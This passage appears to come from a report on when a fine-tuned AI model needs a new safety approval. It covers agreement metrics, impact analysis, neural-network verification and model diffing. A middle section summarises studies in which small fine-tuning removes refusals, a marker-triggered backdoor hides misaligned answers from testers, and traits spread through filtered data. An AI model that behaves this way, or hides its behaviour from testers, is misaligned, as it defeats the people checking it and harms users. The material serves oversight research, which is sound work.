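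Under L1, a model that became one level worse at reasoning is as far from the original as one that became one level better, though a regulator would probably worry about them for different reasons. The profile also leaves out what a model tends to do with its abilities. If fine-tuning stopped A from refusing harmful requests and changed nothing else, the distance could be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile, which is the part that matters most for a claim like C2, but leave this to future work.

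Their alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question, using a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). It applies to multiple-choice tests and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*O* is the observed agreement. For each question, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all the questions. *E* is the expected agreement. If *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then

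*E* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*n* − 1).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected from independent models. A simpler version assigns probability 1 to each model's chosen answer.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get 80 right. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. Then *O* = 0.76 and *E* = 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, so CAPA is about 0.31. The models have the same accuracy, but each gets 10 questions right that the other gets wrong. A capability profile could easily fail to show this difference, since it depends on the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty.

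The full version of CAPA can give a model a low score even against itself, which makes it awkward to use on closely related models. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three, on every question. Compared with itself, it has *O* = 0.52 and *E* = 0.52, so its CAPA is 0, the same score as two unrelated models. Only a model that puts all its probability on one option each time is certain to score 1 against itself. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore first work out what A scores against itself.

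Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider easier-to-measure proxies that describe the modification instead of its results: money spent, computing power, the amount and variety of data, and the "strength" of the change, such as how many weights it altered. Their usefulness depends on the kind of change. For quantisation, which means storing weights less precisely, only strength is useful. It also matters whether a change adds or removes a skill, because removing one is much easier.

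Nobody can yet predict behaviour from these proxies with confidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. They instead propose experiments in which researchers would, for example, convert several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each model's capability profile changes, and set a limit on the proxy only if it predicts that change well enough.

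They do not set a threshold for any of their measures, because they regard that as mostly a policy choice and had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would classify as new. This is fair, but it means a regulator could measure how much a model has changed and still not know whether the change requires a new approval.

### Triggers based on size and triggers based on effect

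The Commission's one-third rule is based on the size of the change, while most of the older rules are based on its effect. A company can work out how much computing the training will use before it starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards without understanding the model. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to safety. A short fine-tuning run could remove A's refusals, while a long one could teach it Finnish grammar and change little else.

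Rules based on effect sort changes by what matters, but applying them may require much of the assessment that the sorting was supposed to avoid. Aircraft engineers can often avoid this problem. They know what a bracket holds up, so they can predict what a new bracket will affect and then test the prediction. A developer has no comparable way to predict which of A's safety claims will still hold after fine-tuning.

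The rules classify B differently. Suppose the developer trained B on its 20,000 dialogues three times, at 1,000 tokens per dialogue, for a total of 60 million tokens, while A's original training used 10 trillion. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation in both cases, so the fine-tuning used about 0.0006% as much as the original training. If an outside company made the same change, it would use less than 1/50,000 of the computation needed to reach the one-third threshold. Since B's developer also made A, the threshold doesn't apply, and B counts as the same model.

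In aviation terms, the fine-tuning is a major change, because its purpose is to alter how the model operates. The conversion to 8 bits might count as minor if tests showed no appreciable effect. B is probably not a significant change under 21.101, since it has the same architecture as A and serves the same users. Putting B on a public help desk would make the change significant, because it would invalidate an assumption behind the approval. The car rules would probably require an extension, because the old tests for C2 are no longer enough. If A were a high-risk system under the AI Act, B would fit recital 128's broad wording unless the developer had planned the change in advance. Under SB 53, the developer would decide by its own criteria, if A were large enough for the law to apply.

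### Putting the eight questions to B

The terms in the nuclear questions need AI equivalents. A's safety case replaces the safety analysis report, a harmful answer that reaches a user counts as an accident, and the refusals, filter and sandbox count as the safety equipment.

| Question for B | Can the developer answer it? |
|---|---|
| Do harmful answers reach users more often? | Yes, by testing B with the filter running |
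| Do the safeguards fail more often? | For the sandbox, perhaps from its design; for the refusals and filter, by testing |
| Does a harmful answer do more damage? | Partly, by repeating the tests for C1, which may miss some abilities |
| Are the consequences worse when a safeguard fails? | Partly, by checking how many of B's harmful answers the filter still catches |
| Can B cause a kind of harm that the safety case doesn't cover? | Not with confidence |
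| Can a safeguard fail with a result that the safety case doesn't cover? | Not with confidence |
| Does B break or alter a fixed limit, such as the 0.3% in C2? | Yes, by testing |
| Has the developer changed its test methods? | Yes, from its own records |

The two questions about new kinds of failure are the hardest to answer. In a reactor, most of the danger comes from radioactive material getting out, and engineers know which barriers it would have to pass. A language model can do harm in as many ways as people can use text and tools, and C1 to C4 cover only a few of them. For example, the support dialogues might teach B to keep customers happy by promising refunds that the company doesn't owe. A's safety case doesn't cover false promises, so the correct answer would be yes and B would need a new approval, but a developer that hadn't noticed the problem would answer no.

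A cautious developer could therefore hardly ever answer no to all eight questions. Nearly every fine-tuned model would go to the regulator, so the rule would do little to separate changes that need a new approval from those that don't. The regulator could make the questions about new failures answerable by restricting them to a published list of harms, but they would then miss the unlisted failures they are meant to catch.

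The developer can build B and test it thoroughly before any customer uses it, whereas a plant operator often has to judge a change to the plant before making it. For most of the questions, a regulator could therefore ask for B's test results instead of a prediction.

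## Tracing what a change can affect

B's developer can answer most questions about B by testing it, but first has to know which tests to repeat. That depends on *I*, the set of claims that the change can affect. Engineers find such a set with a change impact analysis, in which they start from the item that changed, follow every connection that could carry an effect, and list everything they reach. They reuse the old evidence for anything they don't reach.

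### Following a change through a small program

Suppose a small program controls an electric water boiler. A function called `average` takes the mean of the last ten readings from a temperature sensor, which sends ten readings a second. The program has five other functions:

- `heat` switches the heater on below 60 °C and off above 65 °C.
- `cutoff` disconnects the power if the water passes 90 °C.
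- `alarm` sounds a buzzer once `cutoff` has acted.
- `display` shows the temperature.
- `lock` disables the buttons so that children can't change the settings.

The number on the display flickers, so an engineer changes one number in the code to make `average` use the last 50 readings. The engineer then looks for data dependencies, meaning functions that use the value `average` returns, and finds `heat`, `cutoff` and `display`. The engineer also looks for control dependencies, where one function determines whether another runs. `alarm` never uses the temperature, but it runs only after `cutoff` has acted, so the change can affect it. Neither kind of dependency connects `average` to `lock`.

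The engineer also follows traceability links, which are recorded connections between code, requirements, hazards and tests. They lead from `cutoff` to a requirement that the power goes off within two seconds of the water passing 90 °C. That requirement exists because the boiler could burst, and a timed test provides the evidence that it is met.

The test result no longer counts, because it came from the old version of `average`. The edit was meant to steady the display, but it also made the protection against bursting too slow, so the test will fail if the engineer repeats it. When the temperature rises steadily, the mean of the last *n* readings equals the temperature (*n* − 1)/2 readings ago. This delay is 0.45 seconds with ten readings and 2.45 seconds with 50.

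Jönsson and Lindvall, in *Impact Analysis*, give standard names for the sets involved. The starting impact set contains the items the engineer initially expects to change, here only `average`. The estimated impact set adds everything the analysis reaches. The actual impact set contains what the change affected, and ideally it is the same as the estimated set.

The method is useful only if there are some items that a change cannot affect. Jönsson and Lindvall give an example with six linked items in which every item eventually affects every other, and this is a common problem in software. Engineers can limit it by ignoring connections beyond a certain distance, or by following only the types of link they expect to carry a change. They can also use slicing, which separates the code connected to a chosen variable from the rest of the program. Changes around that variable are then guaranteed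 not to affect the rest.

### What safety standards ask for

Chapter 11 of the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) lists ten analyses for a software change. For the boiler they would look like this:

| Analysis | Question about the boiler |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, code and tests have links to `average`? |
| Memory margin | Is there enough memory left after storing 50 readings? |
| Timing margin | Does the calculation still finish before the next reading arrives? |
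| Data flow | Which functions use the new average? |
| Control flow | Do any functions now run in a different order, or not at all? |
| Input and output | Does the program still handle the sensor and the power switch correctly? |
| Development environment and process | Did the engineer use the same compiler and settings? |
| Operational characteristics | Do changes to filters, limits or similar settings have harmful effects? |
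| Certification maintenance requirements | Does the boiler now need different periodic checks? |
| Partitioning | Does the change weaken any barrier that protects critical code? |

An average over recent readings is a kind of filter, so an engineer working through the list would have had a second chance to notice the delay.

The order also gives warning signs that a change could affect safety, such as having less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of the time margin left, or having to redo more than half of the analysis of how components exchange data and control each other. It rules out counting lines of code to decide whether a change is minor. For instance, adjusting a setting within a range that engineers have already tested and approved might be minor, however many lines it takes.

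This chapter is no longer in force. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted it and eleven others because newer documents covered their topics or the FAA had dropped those topics. The current text on impact analysis is in the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which has a shorter list and offers it as best practice instead of guidance. It still tells engineers to consider the items a change affects as well as the ones they edited.

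ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires an impact analysis for each change request. Engineers have to identify the type of change, the documents and components it affects, and its possible effect on safety. In an earlier step, they check whether a reused item is going into a different environment, a check that the Ariane 5 project missed. In the *Impact Analysis Template* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, for example, users list every affected item by following the existing links between requirements, architecture and code, and note which other change requests the change depends on.

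A change to one part of a system can affect another part through its safety requirements instead of its code. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a powered sliding door that must not open above 15 km/h. A controller checks the speed, and so does a separate switch on the power line. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers use lower grades for two independent parts that back each other up. If the manufacturer removes the switch, the controller may need a higher grade and more demanding tests, even though nobody has edited it.

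The nuclear equivalent is much shorter. IEEE 7-4.3.2, a standard for computers in the safety systems of nuclear plants, calls for a record of the reason for each software change, the software it affects and its impact on the system.

### How well people and tools do it

Lindvall and Sandahl's *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (1998) reports a four-year study of a commercial project at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, in which developers predicted which parts of the program they would have to change to meet new requirements. According to the figures Jönsson and Lindvall give, the developers predicted changes to 30 of the program's 136 classes (units of code) and ended up changing 94. All 30 predictions were right, but they missed 64 classes, about two thirds of those they changed. For individual requirements, they changed between one and seven times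 as many classes as they had predicted.

This was one project, and the developers made their predictions before they had designed the changes. They were also predicting where they would have to edit, which should be easier than predicting side effects. But nearly all their errors were omissions, which are dangerous because nobody will check an item that isn't on the list. Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers didn't know how good their predictions were, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

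Software tools raise more false alarms and still miss many real effects. Cai and Santelices (2015), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis*, tested a tool that watches a program run and flags every function that executes after the one about to change. They then made the changes and compared the program's behaviour before and after. On average, only 38–50% of the flagged functions were affected. The tool found 50–56% of the affected functions in most experiments, and 87% in one set of bug fixes prepared by other researchers. It did worse on real changes by developers than on artificial ones.

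Some of the misses happen because a function runs only after the change. If the boiler's engineer ran this tool on a test in which the water stayed below 90 °C, the tool would leave out `alarm`, because `alarm` would never have run.

Much of this work was manual a decade ago and may still be. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, collected 97 valid responses from people in 28 countries and 16 fields, most commonly aerospace. When source code changed, 32% of those who answered did the impact analysis entirely by hand. For changes in assumptions and operating conditions, the figure was 68%. De la Vara and colleagues point out that Ariane 5 was lost through a change of this kind. They recruited volunteers, partly through online professional groups, and asked how people did the analysis, not how often they got it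 wrong.

### Why a network has no useful dependency map

In the boiler program, the engineer could leave `lock` alone because nothing connected it to `average`. Similarly, B's developer would need at least some of A's safety claims to have no connection to the weights that fine-tuning changed.

A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, … and calculates each of its outputs as a weighted sum:

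*h*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + …

After a simple further operation on each sum, the next layer combines all the *h* values in the same way. Changing the weight *w*₁₂ changes *h*₁, which goes into every output of the next layer. The effect can then reach every later layer and every answer. The usual ways of limiting the analysis don't help, because the connections are all of the same type and every answer is equally far from the change. Some large models send each token through only some of their parts, called experts, but other layers still process every token.

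The developer might instead try to guarantee an upper limit on the size of the effect. If each layer can multiply a disturbance by at most 1.5, the limit for 60 layers is 1.5⁶⁰, or about 37 billion. Real networks are far less sensitive than this for nearly all inputs, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, and one this loose would be useless.

The FAA has dealt with a small version of this problem. Its 2003 order covers software with trim values, which are settings the user may adjust. If several of these values affect safety, testing each one through its range is generally not enough, because some combinations may be unsafe. The FAA therefore generally accepted only sets of values verified together. A language model has billions of such values, and A's approval covers one set of them.

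*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and other engineers at Google, calls the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to training data and settings as well as inputs, because a learning system mixes all its sources of information. Suppose a model estimates a temperature from two equally noisy thermometers, so training gives each a weight of 0.5. Someone then replaces the first with one whose errors have three times the variance. After retraining, the best weights are 0.25 for the new thermometer and 0.75 for the second. The same fault in the second thermometer now shifts the estimate by 50% more, even though that thermometer has not changed.

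The principle comes from engineering experience and concerns what a change *can* affect. It matters more because developers lack reliable rules of thumb for which changes are harmless. Researchers have found counterexamples to three natural ones: that small changes have small effects, that narrow training data has narrow effects, and that reading the data reveals what a model will learn from it.

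### Ten examples can remove a model's refusals

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*). The training cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of harmful answers on a test of 330 harmful instructions from about 2% to nearly 90%.

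Conventional programs can be just as fragile. Jönsson and Lindvall mention that some of the most expensive programming errors known by 1983 each came from changing one digit in a previously correct program. But an engineer can usually trace what a digit in a program does.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public dataset of mostly harmless instructions and answers, and the results are more worrying for B. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to over 30%, and a small Llama 2 model's rose from under 1% to about 16%. Both models are now obsolete, and the damage depended on the training settings, with higher learning rates generally doing more harm. Still, B's 20,000 support dialogues are much more like Alpaca than like the ten harmful examples, and C2 allows a rate of only 0.3%.

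### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the resulting model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Some answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity.

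Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause. Another model, trained to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request, gave misaligned answers almost only when the marker was present. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have found practically none.

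The insecure-code model also still refused most openly harmful requests. An assessor who repeated only the test for C2 might therefore have passed it, even though it was giving harmful advice in answer to innocent questions.

Later experiments have produced the same effect with other data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial data. After the fine-tuning, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

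Such rates are imprecise. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that most studies use a small set of questions and let another language model judge the answers, so the result depends on the questions, the judge and the cutoff score for misalignment. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested eight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets, and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had very different mixtures of bad behaviour. A developer who knows only that a dataset causes broad misalignment therefore doesn't know which safety claims to worry about most.

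Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning changes a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt, in similar ways on related and unrelated prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions overlapped to a moderate or high degree. In the boiler program, the equivalent would be finding that `lock` had used `average` all along.

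### Traits hidden in harmless data

A developer who read the 20,000 dialogues and removed anything suspicious would catch insecure code, but not the effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

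Bad behaviour spread in the same way. After a model became misaligned through training on insecure code, copies trained on its filtered output gave misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time, even though the filtering had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, and a short derivation shows why a common origin matters. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let the first model (the teacher) have weights θ + ε*d*, where *d* is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about ε*Jd*. Now train the second model (the student) to imitate them, with one small step of size η that reduces the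 squared error. Its weights move by

Δ = ηε*J*ᵀ*Jd*.

The component of this movement along *d* is proportional to

*d*ᵀΔ = ηε‖*Jd*‖²,

which is a square times positive numbers and so can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it moves towards it unless *Jd* is zero. The derivation holds only for small steps and identical starting weights, although the experiments showed the effect in full training runs as well.

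A predecessor and its successor share this kind of common origin. Suppose the company generated some of the support dialogues using another fine-tuned version of A that had learned to tell customers whatever pleased them. B could learn the same habit from those dialogues, even if no reader would notice it in them. B's change record should therefore also name any model that generated training data, because that model's faults are relevant to B's approval.

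### Most fine-tuning changes much less

These experiments were mostly designed to find problems, and companies routinely fine-tune models without producing one that calls for the end of humanity. Domingues and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that ordinary fine-tuning has milder effects. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with benign answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

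This seems to conflict with the Alpaca result. The two studies used different models, tests and training settings, and Domingues and colleagues trained gently, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate. They also deliberately chose well-behaved answers, while B's dialogues are whatever the support staff wrote. Even "almost no increase" may be too much for B. If its rate of harmful compliance rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, the change would hardly show on most benchmarks, but C2 would be false.

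There is also evidence that broad misalignment depends on particular directions in a model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When researchers repeated the training but removed one small group of directions from the activations at every step, the rate was 0%. Removing a random group of the same size left it at 27.5%. If this holds for other models and datasets, a developer could block directions known to be involved before training begins. That would protect against this kind of misalignment but not necessarily against other damage, such as weaker refusals.

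Predicting the effects may also become possible. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is the closest thing here to a real impact analysis for a network. However, they studied training already known to cause broad misalignment, and predicting which answers such training will damage is easier than predicting whether a new dataset will cause any damage.

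In an impact analysis, a claim is "affected" if somebody has to check it again, even though it may still be true. Evidence that most fine-tuning does little harm gives the developer a reason to expect B to pass, but the check is still necessary because nobody can yet tell in advance which cases are harmless.

### The affected set for B

The FAA's list still works for the ordinary software around B. Converting the weights to 8 bits roughly halves the memory they need, and engineers can measure the new response time. They can also review the new inference code line by line and confirm that B receives and returns text in the same format as A. But when they analyse traceability, data flow and control flow, they find that a change to the weights could affect any behaviour that comes from them, so every claim that depends on the weights has to go into *I*. This is true of both entries in B's change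 record, since rounding the weights to 8 bits also changes nearly all of them.

C1 and C2 are claims about what the model can and will do, so the change can affect both. It can also affect C3, even though the filter is identical. The filter's 95% success rate was measured on A's harmful answers, and B may phrase its own in the friendly style of a support agent, which the filter might catch less often.

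C4 needs no new evidence if the sandbox doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour. If it does rely on it, all four claims need new evidence. The engineers can check this by tracing the sandbox's code in the same way as the boiler's.

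## Comparing the two networks from the inside

The impact analysis put every claim that depends on B's weights into *I*, because a change to any weight can affect any answer. But it only followed connections and ignored the size of the changes. Some tools compare the numbers inside both networks. If one of them could prove that fine-tuning did not change a behaviour, the developer could remove the claim about that behaviour from *I* and keep the old evidence for it.

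### How to prove something about a network

A test checks one input, while formal verification tools try to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a possibly infinite set.

Suppose a tiny network measures how far a room is from its target temperature. Its input *x* runs from −1 (much too cold) to 1 (much too hot). It has two neurons, and each applies ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

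*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *f*(*x*) = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

An input of −0.4 gives *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 0.4, so the output is 0.4.

Suppose a tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out the range of each neuron. Both range from 0 to 1, so the sum could be as high as 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never active together, but this calculation ignores that. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *h*₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. This completes the proof in three calculations, including the failed first attempt.

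Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could require checking up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good tools choose splits that settle many cases at once. But Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A method that is fast on every network therefore probably doesn't exist.

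### Bounding the difference between two networks

Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the weight in *h*₁ from 1 to 1.1 and the weight in *h*₂ from −1 to −0.9. The new network is

*f*′(*x*) = ReLU(1.1*x*) + ReLU(−0.9*x*).

If a tool computes each network's output range separately, it gets 0 to 2 for both. From those ranges alone, the difference between the outputs could be anything from −2 to 2, which is too wide a range to be useful.

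Differential verification tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Before ReLU, the old and new versions of each neuron differ by 0.1*x*, which is at most 0.1 in size. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each neuron still differs by at most 0.1 after it, and the outputs differ by at most 0.2. Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 gives the exact limit, 0.1. Since *f* never exceeds 1, *f*′ never exceeds 1.1, so the new network also stays within the old limit of 1.5.

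In a deeper network, the tool repeats this at every layer. If *h* and *h*′ are the values that enter a layer in the old and new networks, and *W* and *W*′ are the layer's weights, then

*W*′*h*′ − *Wh* = *W*′(*h*′ − *h*) + (*W*′ − *W*)*h*.

The term *W*′(*h*′ − *h*) is the difference inherited from earlier layers, and (*W*′ − *W*)*h* is what this layer's own changes add.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced *ReluDiff*, a method for proving that two networks, *f* and *f*′, satisfy |*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in a chosen set. They first gave two older tools a pair of identical networks. One tool ran for several hours without proving that the networks agreed, and the other could not have proved it however long it ran, while ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

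Their main experiment resembles B's conversion to 8 bits. They shortened the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16 and tried to prove 842 limits on the effect. ReluDiff proved 745, while neither of the older tools proved more than 413. The networks had between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons and performed tasks such as reading handwritten digits or advising pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Proof was already difficult for the largest network, for which ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 limits when every pixel of an image could vary slightly.

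Later tools are faster. *NeuroDiff* (2020), by the same group, loses less information at each step because it keeps more of its limits as formulas instead of plain numbers. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called VeryDiff. On problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was a median of 43 times as fast as NeuroDiff for the aircraft networks and 4.5 times as fast for the digit readers. On small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN, it was typically over 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose tool that has won the field's main competition every year since 2021. VeryDiff also proved 77 cases on those networks, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

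### When "the same" is the wrong goal

Differential verification compares a network with its predecessor. The old network serves as the standard, so nobody has to write a specification of what the new one should do. This is a big advantage because, as Teuber and colleagues point out, researchers have solved the problem of writing such specifications only in part, if at all.

Comparing the networks' internals makes sense for B only as a check on the conversion to 8 bits, which is supposed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The developer could compare the converted model with the fine-tuned one it came from. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the answers, so even a perfect tool comparing A with B would only report a difference the developer already knew about.

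Even for the conversion, a limit on the difference in outputs may not meet the assessor's needs, because a tiny change in a language model's next-token scores can alter its answer. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the differences between two networks doesn't help prove that they always choose the same answer. They also think such proofs are typically impossible over large sets of inputs, because removing parts of a network to make it smaller always changes some of its choices.

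They suggest requiring the same answer only where the old network was confident. If the old network gives its answer a probability of at least δ, that answer's score leads every other score by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, the lead is about 2.2. If no score changes by more than 1 between the two networks, the lead can shrink by at most 2, and the answer stays the same. This is a sensible compromise for a classifier, but a language model often gives even its most likely token a much lower probability, because there are many reasonable ways to continue a sentence.

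### Reusing an old proof

Incremental verification proves the original claim again for the new network but saves time by using the earlier proof as a guide. In the temperature example, the tool had to split the problem at *x* = 0 to prove that *f* stays below 1.5. For *f*′ it can start with that split, so the proof takes two calculations instead of three. These show that the output is at most 1.1 on one side and 0.9 on the other.

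*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that reuses the old network's proof to verify the new one. IVAN stores the tree of splits from the old proof, removes the splits that achieved little, and starts the new proof from what remains. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. In the best case it was 43 times as fast, cutting a proof from 76 seconds to under 2.

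The time saved depends on how much the network has changed. For the image classifiers, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting again after conversion to 16-bit integers, but only 1.3 to 2 times as fast after conversion to 8-bit ones. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than starting again for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

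Still, this is a much safer kind of reuse than the argument from A to B. IVAN proves the claim for the new network in full, using the old proof only as a guide to where to split. If the guide is poor, the developer loses time, but the conclusion is still correct. The developer doesn't need to know what changed.

Another approach is to allow for changes when making the first proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with a range. In the example, a tool could prove the claim for all weights from 0.9 to 1.1 in *h*₁ and from −1.1 to −0.9 in *h*₂, so the proof would cover *f*′ before anyone had trained it. Researchers are still developing both ideas. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes a method for verifying networks whose weights may vary. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*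 (2026) records combinations of splits that a tool has already ruled out, so later proofs can skip them.

### The largest networks so far

The field's annual competition gives a good idea of what researchers consider worth attempting. These are some of the networks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list:

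| Network | Weights | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A sentence and its rewordings all get the same label |
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | The network follows ten rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | An image keeps its label under small changes |
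| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when some or all of its pixels change |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network was the same in 2025. The claims checked in the competition were mostly about a single network, but its new file format, released in 2026, can also express claims about several networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of relationships between different runs of a network as "much underexplored", and the paper's own tool compares two runs of the same network.

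Memory is one practical limit on these proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network with its weights divided between two graphics processors. They found that the extra numbers the proof method keeps for each neuron used most of the memory, so dividing the weights solves only part of the problem.

### Why these proofs don't reach a language model

If A has 70 billion weights, it is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the competition and about a million times the size of the vision transformers, which are closer to A in design. The competition entrants made those transformers shallow and narrow because normal ones were too hard.

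The inputs are a further obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Tools for images can handle infinitely many inputs by treating a small range of pixel values as one block, since pictures within that block look alike. Text has no such blocks, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. The sentence classifier in the competition avoids this difficulty because a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with sets of paraphrases inside a transformer, but is aimed at models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, both from 2019.

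A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". The developer could use a second network, a harm classifier, to label answers as harmful or harmless and try to prove that B never produces an answer labelled harmful. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a similar method. One network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools must prove that the estimate is close to the request. If the estimates are wrong, the proof can succeed even when a picture shows the car at the wrong distance. Similarly, even a perfect proof about B would not rule out harmful answers that the harm classifier labels harmless.

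Progress on scale could be quick. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. But a faster tool would still need a definition of harm.

Weaker methods may be useful sooner. *SimCert* (2026) aims for a probabilistic certificate, rather than a full proof, that a compressed network behaves like the original. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) works with large models, but it checks whether two pieces of software implement the same model. That could help B's developer check its new inference code, but not its changed weights.

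### Looking for what changed

In model diffing, researchers compare two related models to find out what training changed, without trying to prove anything about every input.

The most obvious way to compare the networks is by their weights, but this can mislead in both directions. If the temperature network's two neurons swap places, so that *h*₁ has the weight −1 and *h*₂ has the weight 1, each of their weights changes by 200% of its size, but the output stays the same. Conversely, small changes can matter a great deal, as the fine-tuned computer-use model showed.

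Comparing activations brings researchers closer to behaviour. They run both models on the same *n* texts, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*_B(*x*ᵢ) − *h*_A(*x*ᵢ)).

Differences that vary from text to text mostly cancel out, and any consistent shift remains. Suppose B's activations shift in the same direction on texts about gardening, football and tax. To find out what the direction means, researchers can add it to A's activations and read what A then writes. If A starts apologising to customers, the direction probably came from the support dialogues.

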